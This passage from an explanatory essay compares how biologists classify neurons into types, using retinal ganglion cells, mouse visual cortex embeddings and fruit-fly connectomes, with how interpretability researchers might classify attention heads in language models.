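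Sorting cells by fuzzy membership still depends on the researcher's choices. All the cells formed a single class at high values of μ, and more types appeared as Battaglia and colleagues lowered it. They also started the algorithm with centres from an earlier k-means analysis of the same cells, to make the results easy to compare. The similarity between the new archetypes and the old clusters is therefore weak evidence for either.

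Intermediate membership can also have more than one cause. A cell halfway between two types gets about equal membership in both, but so does an outlier very far from both, because its two distances are nearly the same in proportion. Researchers need to look at the distances themselves to tell a blend from an outlier. The same would apply to an attention head that a fuzzy method described as half induction head and half local head.

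### Type or temporary state?

All these classifications assume that the measurements reflect what kind of cell a neuron is, but gene expression also changes with a cell's surroundings and activity. In their 2026 article on the debate, Yang and colleagues examine how much of a neuron's apparent identity remains when its surroundings and activity change. They grew neurons from the cortex of newborn mice in a dish for 14 days, without their normal layers and connections, then used eight automated methods to match each cell to types found in intact mouse brains.

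With the best-matching reference data, 80% of the cells were in clusters where the methods mostly agreed on the broad family. Agreement was lower for finer types in every comparison, so Yang and colleagues used only the family labels for the rest of their analysis. When they tested the procedure on cells from intact brains, the finer types were also somewhat harder to identify, so growing cells in a dish was not the only cause of the lower agreement.

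Two groups of cultured cells did not clearly match any known family, but they are not necessarily new types. Their usual marker genes were only weakly active, and Yang and colleagues suggest that genes related to the cells' current state may have obscured the genes that normally identify them. Across the whole culture, genes involved in metabolism and making proteins were more active than in intact brains, while genes involved in communication between neurons were less active. Lower data quality may also have contributed, since the researchers detected fewer genes in the cultured cells.

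Type is hard to separate from state in this kind of data because sequencing usually captures each cell only once. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, can run the same attention head on prose, computer code and repeated random tokens to see whether two apparent types are one head responding to different inputs.

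## Do neurons fall into types when sorted by what they do?

Gene expression alone does not show what a cell does in the brain. Researchers can also sort neurons by their responses or their connections, which is closer to sorting attention heads by where they attend or what they write. By these measures, neurons in the retina fall into fairly clear types, but excitatory neurons in the mouse visual cortex do not seem to. When researchers examined a second fruit fly brain, they found about two-thirds of the types that had been proposed from the first.

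### Ganglion cells in the mouse retina

Retinal ganglion cells carry the retina's output to the rest of the brain. In *Unified classification of mouse retinal ganglion cells*, Goetz, Jessen and colleagues (2022) recorded 1,859 of these cells and sorted them into 42 types, which they estimate cover 89% of the population. They recorded one cell at a time and flashed spots of 12 sizes at the centre of its receptive field, the area where light affects the cell. The responses to spots distinguished 34 types. Moving bars and gratings added eight more by separating cells that prefer different directions or orientations.

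Goetz and colleagues also obtained the shapes of 136 recorded cells and the gene expression of 103. They used these cells to link their types to two larger published datasets, one with the shapes of 381 cells and the other with gene expression from 35,699. Many of the types each matched a single gene-expression cluster. In 30 of the 32 types they could test, cells with the same responses were also more alike in shape than average. One gene marks a set of nine clusters, and they matched six of these to their types. All six types respond briefly to light, respond much less to large spots, and branch at the same depth in the retina.

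The match is not perfect, since three types that prefer different directions of motion all fell into one gene-expression cluster. Goetz and colleagues also assigned the types by hand, and they acknowledge that human bias could have affected the result. A program trained on their labels identified the type of a new cell 59% of the time, compared with 3% expected by chance, but it never recognised nine of the types. The researchers attribute this to the small number of training examples for rare types. *Intrinsic electrical diversity of PV+ retinal ganglion cells* (2026), a later study by other researchers, matched its cells to types in this catalogue by their shape and firing, so the descriptions are specific enough for others to use.

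The retina also offers a test that does not depend on anyone's choice of measurements. Cells of many retinal types are spaced regularly, in a pattern called a mosaic, so that together they cover the whole visual field. If a researcher merges two types, some cells in the merged group will sit too close together, and if she splits one type, each half will have gaps in its mosaic. Ströh, Ebert and colleagues (2026), in *Eyewire II*, applied this test to bipolar cells in nearly a square millimetre of mouse retina, reconstructed from electron microscope images. They classified the cells by shape and recovered all 15 known types, with very few violations of the regular spacing.

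Even in the retina, a cell's responses depend on what the experimenter shows it. One ganglion cell type fires when a small spot appears, but if the spot is large, it fires when the spot disappears. A laboratory that used only large stimuli would therefore put it in the wrong group. Another type makes up 5.8% of ganglion cells and forms a convincing mosaic, but Goetz and colleagues did not find it in thousands of recordings. They suspect it does not respond to their standard stimuli. Ströh and colleagues found that the responses of some types differed between neighbouring patches of the same retina, probably because earlier stimuli had exposed the patches recorded later to light.

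Goetz and colleagues also asked whether types that are close in one kind of measurement are close in the others. The overlap was modest, and for many types it was about what chance would produce. In the retina, the measurements agree on the individual types but much less on how to group them into families. The reverse is true in the cortex, where gene expression, shape and firing agree more on the broad families than on the finest types.

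### Giving each cortical neuron an embedding

Cortical neurons respond to complicated combinations of features, so a few spots and bars do not describe them well. Researchers instead train a neural network to predict how thousands of recorded neurons respond to images. All the neurons share the main part of the network, which turns an image into a set of visual features. Each neuron then has its own location in the image and its own list of weights, z. If φ is the list of features at that location, the predicted response is:

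r = zᵀφ

The list z is the neuron's embedding. Two neurons with similar embeddings respond to similar features, even if they respond to different parts of the image.

If neurons come in functional types, their embeddings should form clusters. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (Nellen, Turishcheva et al., 2025) cites four earlier attempts to find such clusters, none of which found well-separated groups. Retraining the models also changed which neurons were grouped together. This could mean that the cortex has no discrete functional types, or that the models scatter neurons of the same type because nothing in training favors placing them close together.

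### A loss that rewards clusters

Nellen and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by rewarding the model for clustering its embeddings. If real types exist, they reasoned, this should make the embeddings more consistent between training runs or improve the model's predictions. Their method works as follows:

1. Train the model to predict responses until it does so reasonably well.
2. Run k-means on the embeddings to get a starting centre for each cluster.
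3. Calculate the probability qᵢⱼ that neuron i belongs to cluster j, then update each cluster's centre and its spread in every dimension.
4. Adjust the network and the embeddings to reduce the total loss, and repeat from step 3.

The total loss is:

L = prediction loss + β × D(P‖Q)

Q contains the current probabilities and P contains sharper versions of them. To get P, the method squares each probability, divides it by the size of the cluster and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a neuron belongs to one cluster with probability 0.7 and to another of equal size with probability 0.3. The targets are then 0.84 and 0.16, so training pulls the neuron towards the cluster it more probably belongs to. The number β sets the strength of this pull.

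An older version of the method used the same fixed spread for every cluster. When Nellen and colleagues tested it on 2,500 artificial neurons in two clearly separate groups, it moved both cluster centres to the same point. Identical centres make every neuron equally likely to belong to each cluster, which reduces the clustering loss to zero without separating the groups. The new version learns the spread of each cluster and recovered both groups.

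The researchers then tried the method on ganglion cells from a marmoset retina, where biologists already accept that types exist. The 145 labelled cells belonged to four types, one with only five members. They compared training runs using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if two runs group the cells identically and about 0 if they agree only by chance. The index was 0.96, higher than for k-means or another standard method, and the model still predicted responses well. The clusters also matched the labels almost perfectly, but those labels came from an earlier clustering of the cells' responses. The match therefore shows that two functional measurements agree, not that function agrees with anatomy.

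The main experiment used 54,569 excitatory neurons from the primary visual cortex of seven mice. Nobody knows how many types to expect there, so Nellen and colleagues tried every multiple of five from 5 to 60 clusters. As they raised β, the groups looked more separate on a t-SNE plot. Low values of β roughly doubled agreement between runs without worsening the model's predictions. At higher values, the predictions got worse and agreement stopped improving. The plots with the clearest separation therefore came from models that had lost real differences between neurons.

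Agreement between runs also showed no clear peak at any number of clusters, whereas Nellen and colleagues would expect a peak at the true number of types. They conclude that excitatory neurons in this area probably form a functional continuum, with some local structure that the clustering loss makes easier to recover.

### How strong is the evidence for a continuum?

The drop in prediction is informative because the clustering loss could plausibly have succeeded. If neurons of the same type had nearly identical response functions, pulling their embeddings together would discard mostly noise. The same method had also worked on the marmoset retina.

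The improvement in consistency is harder to interpret. A method that pulls points towards centres can produce similar clusters across training runs even when the data form a continuum. K-means, for example, divides an evenly filled line in the same place each time. The improvement may also be partly due to a weak baseline. When Nellen and colleagues restarted the standard clustering algorithm on fixed embeddings, its results became very unstable as the number of clusters grew. Above 25 clusters, these restarts disagreed about as much as full retraining runs with the new method.

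The missing peak would be stronger evidence if the researchers had shown that a peak appears in tissue with dozens of known types. The marmoset test involved only four types. They also applied the method to the mouse retina, where consistency improved, but they do not say whether consistency peaked near the known number of types. Types nested inside broader types could also produce several small peaks or none.

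The result also covers only excitatory neurons in the upper layers of the cortex, so it doesn't show whether inhibitory neurons form functional types. *Diversity of omission responses to visual images across brain-wide regions* (2025) describes five functional groups found by clustering neurons in the mouse visual cortex. Three groups became more active in response to images and two became less active. The groups behaved similarly across mice, stayed distinct during spontaneous activity and differed in their connections. One of the suppressed groups included inhibitory VIP cells, but excitatory cells seemed to behave the same way. A functional group can thus be repeatable and still contain several kinds of cell, much as "sink head" can cover heads with unrelated functions.

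The choice of images or films can also change the number of groups. Researchers studying the superior colliculus, a visual area of the midbrain, had earlier found 24 functional types with artificial stimuli. In *Characterize neuronal responses to natural movies in the mouse superior colliculus* (2025), they found 16 clusters with natural films. Some of these clusters differed partly in which region of the screen their neurons responded to. Neurons that respond to different regions receive different input during a film, so they can fall into different clusters even if they process that input in the same way.

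### The model's own structure

An embedding describes a neuron using the features one network has learned, and another network may learn different ones. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) compares eight networks trained on the same recordings from mouse visual cortex, which differ only in the part that processes the images. Two of them predicted the neurons almost equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. But a simple classifier trained to read the orientation of a pattern from each network's internal activity was right 78% of the time for one and 61% for the other. Networks that predict neurons equally well therefore may not describe them in the same terms.

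Clusters inside such a network may also come from its design. In *Manifolds and Modules*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2025) grouped the internal units of a large model of the mouse visual cortex by their responses. Just before the output, the units formed sharply separate clusters, and nearly every cluster came from a single feature map. A feature map is a set of units that apply the same weights at different places in the image, so they must respond alike. Recorded neurons vary more, even within a retinal type. The model reproduced the activity of real neurons by combining many uniform groups with no known counterpart in the brain.

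*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2025) used these models to predict how neurons in three mouse visual areas would respond to 200,000 images. Some neurons responded strongly to only a few images and others to many, with a continuous range in between. This agrees with Nellen and colleagues' conclusion, although neurons could vary smoothly in this one property and still form types in others.

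### Checking fly cell types in a second brain

Fruit-fly researchers have tested cell types more directly, by looking for them in another fly. They use connectomes, which are maps of all the neurons in a piece of tissue and the connections between them. The first large connectome, the hemibrain, covers about half the brain of one female fly. Its makers grouped the neurons by shape into 5,235 types. Most of these types were new, and the evidence for them came from one side of one brain.

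Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, treated each type as a prediction about FlyWire, the whole-brain connectome of another female fly, with 139,255 neurons. They aligned the two brains, used a program to find neurons with similar shapes and reviewed the candidate matches by hand. A type passed if they found a distinct group of neurons with the same properties on both sides of the second brain.

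| Result for the hemibrain type | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found again without changes | 2,920 | 56% |
| Found after merging or splitting | 664 | 13% |
| Not reliably found | 1,651 | 32% |

The failures are surprising because Schlegel and colleagues estimate that 99% of individual hemibrain neurons have a close match in shape in the second brain. The second brain had similar neurons without the same boundaries between types. Many of the missing types belonged to sets of very similar types, in which a neuron in the second brain matched two types, one of those types matched another neuron equally well, and so on. Some types were missing because neurons are cut off at the edges of the hemibrain, but the researchers think most of the missing types reflect the peculiarities of one animal.

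They therefore proposed a new definition. Neurons belong to one type if each of them resembles a particular set of neurons in a second brain more closely than it resembles any other neuron in its own brain. They clustered neurons from the hemibrain and both sides of FlyWire together, then looked for the smallest clusters that contained roughly equal numbers from each of the three. This gives a reason to cut the tree at a particular level, which hierarchical clustering alone does not provide.

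The definition can split types as well as merge them. The hemibrain type AOTU063 has six neurons on each side of the brain, all with the same shape. Their connections divide them into two groups, with the same number of neurons in each group in all three samples, so the type should be split.

It also applies to neurons that have no close match in their own brain. Of the matched types, 59% have only one neuron on each side. Suppose three neurons in one brain lie at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 on some scale, so that within that brain they look like points on a continuum. If their counterparts in other brains always lie within 0.01 of the same positions, pooling the brains produces three tight clusters. If the positions vary by 0.1 from one brain to the next, the pooled neurons fill the scale and no longer form distinct types.

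In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) mapped a third brain, from a male fly, along with its nerve cord, and defined 11,691 types. They found a match in at least one female brain for 96.4% of the male's brain neurons. They had to revise the types of only about 4% of FlyWire neurons, whereas matching the hemibrain to FlyWire had meant revising more than 44% of types. The type definitions seem to be becoming more stable, although the 4% counts neurons while the 44% counts types, and the researchers knew the existing labels when they looked for matches.

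### Why brain cells might have types when heads do not

Biologists explain cell types by development, because the same process controls neurons' shape, chemistry and number. In the central brain of the fly, about 120 stem cells on each side produce most of the neurons. Each stem cell produces its neurons in a fixed order, under the control of its own combination of genes. It usually produces two groups that differ in shape, and the neurons in a group usually release the same chemical signal. The sizes of these groups differ by only about 3% between the left and right sides.

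Attention heads have no such history. The heads in a layer normally start with random weights drawn the same way, and the design doesn't assign any of them to induction. If heads form types, training must be the cause, because it rewards certain jobs and makes some ways of doing them easier to learn. Induction heads from separate training runs resemble each other as bird and bat wings do, because similar demands produced them separately.

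An agreed concept of a type helps to decide borderline cases. Doyle describes how many biologists separate the concept of a species from the criteria for recognising one. They disagree about whether to rely on breeding, ecology or appearance, but widely agree that these are all signs of a separate lineage. Schlegel and colleagues can likewise assign two fly neurons with similar connections to different types because they come from different lineages. Interpretability researchers have several criteria, such as attention scores and the effects of ablation, but no agreed concept to settle disagreements.

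The units also differ, because engineers choose how many heads a layer has, while biologists don't choose where a neuron ends. Heads have no counterpart to the retinal mosaic either, because a single head processes every position in the text, while a retinal type needs many cells to cover the visual field.

### What interpretability researchers can borrow

In other ways, heads are much easier to study. Researchers can read every weight, so they need not infer a head's properties from a second model that may add structure of its own. They can also test a head on any number of texts without earlier texts changing its response to later ones, whereas a retinal cell's response changes with the light it has already received. Goetz and colleagues' missing cell type is a good reason to vary the texts.

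The retinal types are convincing because responses, shape and gene expression agree when they could have disagreed. This kind of check carries over well to attention heads. A comparable test would group heads separately by their attention patterns, by what their OV circuits write and by the effects of removing them, then compare the groups.

Interpretability's greatest advantage over fly research is how much more easily it can obtain a second specimen. Proofreading the male fly connectome took an estimated 44 person-years, while Bali and colleagues trained 50 refits of each of their smaller models. Schlegel and colleagues' definition would also add a baseline that the heads' stability scores lacked, by comparing each head with its nearest neighbour in its own model. Pooling the refits could then show whether a head with no close relatives occupies a position that recurs across them. A failure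 to find matches would be harder to interpret than in flies, since refits may divide the same work among their heads in different ways.

Researchers could also adapt the clustering loss to pull the weights of supposedly similar heads towards a shared centre during training, then check whether the model's predictions get worse. They would need to compare the result with equally strong pulls on randomly chosen groups, because a model with spare capacity might keep its accuracy in both cases.

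Biologists also label cells at several levels of detail, which would work well for attention heads too. FlyWire gives neurons a broad class based on where they carry signals, then narrower classes and finally a cell type. A catalogue of heads could record that a head copies tokens, that it does so by induction, and that it needs a long match. Readers could use the finest level that is accurate for the model they are studying.

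But fine labels can't always be safely merged later. The hemibrain team split types when in doubt, expecting that others could easily combine them. When Schlegel and colleagues used both brains to reclassify one large set of neurons, they got 114 types instead of the hemibrain's 146. Merging old types could not have produced the 33% of new types that were recombinations, because these mixed neurons from several old types that had themselves been divided. A researcher who divides the induction heads of a single model into subtypes runs the same risk, so she should keep the original measurements and check the subtypes in a refit before naming them.
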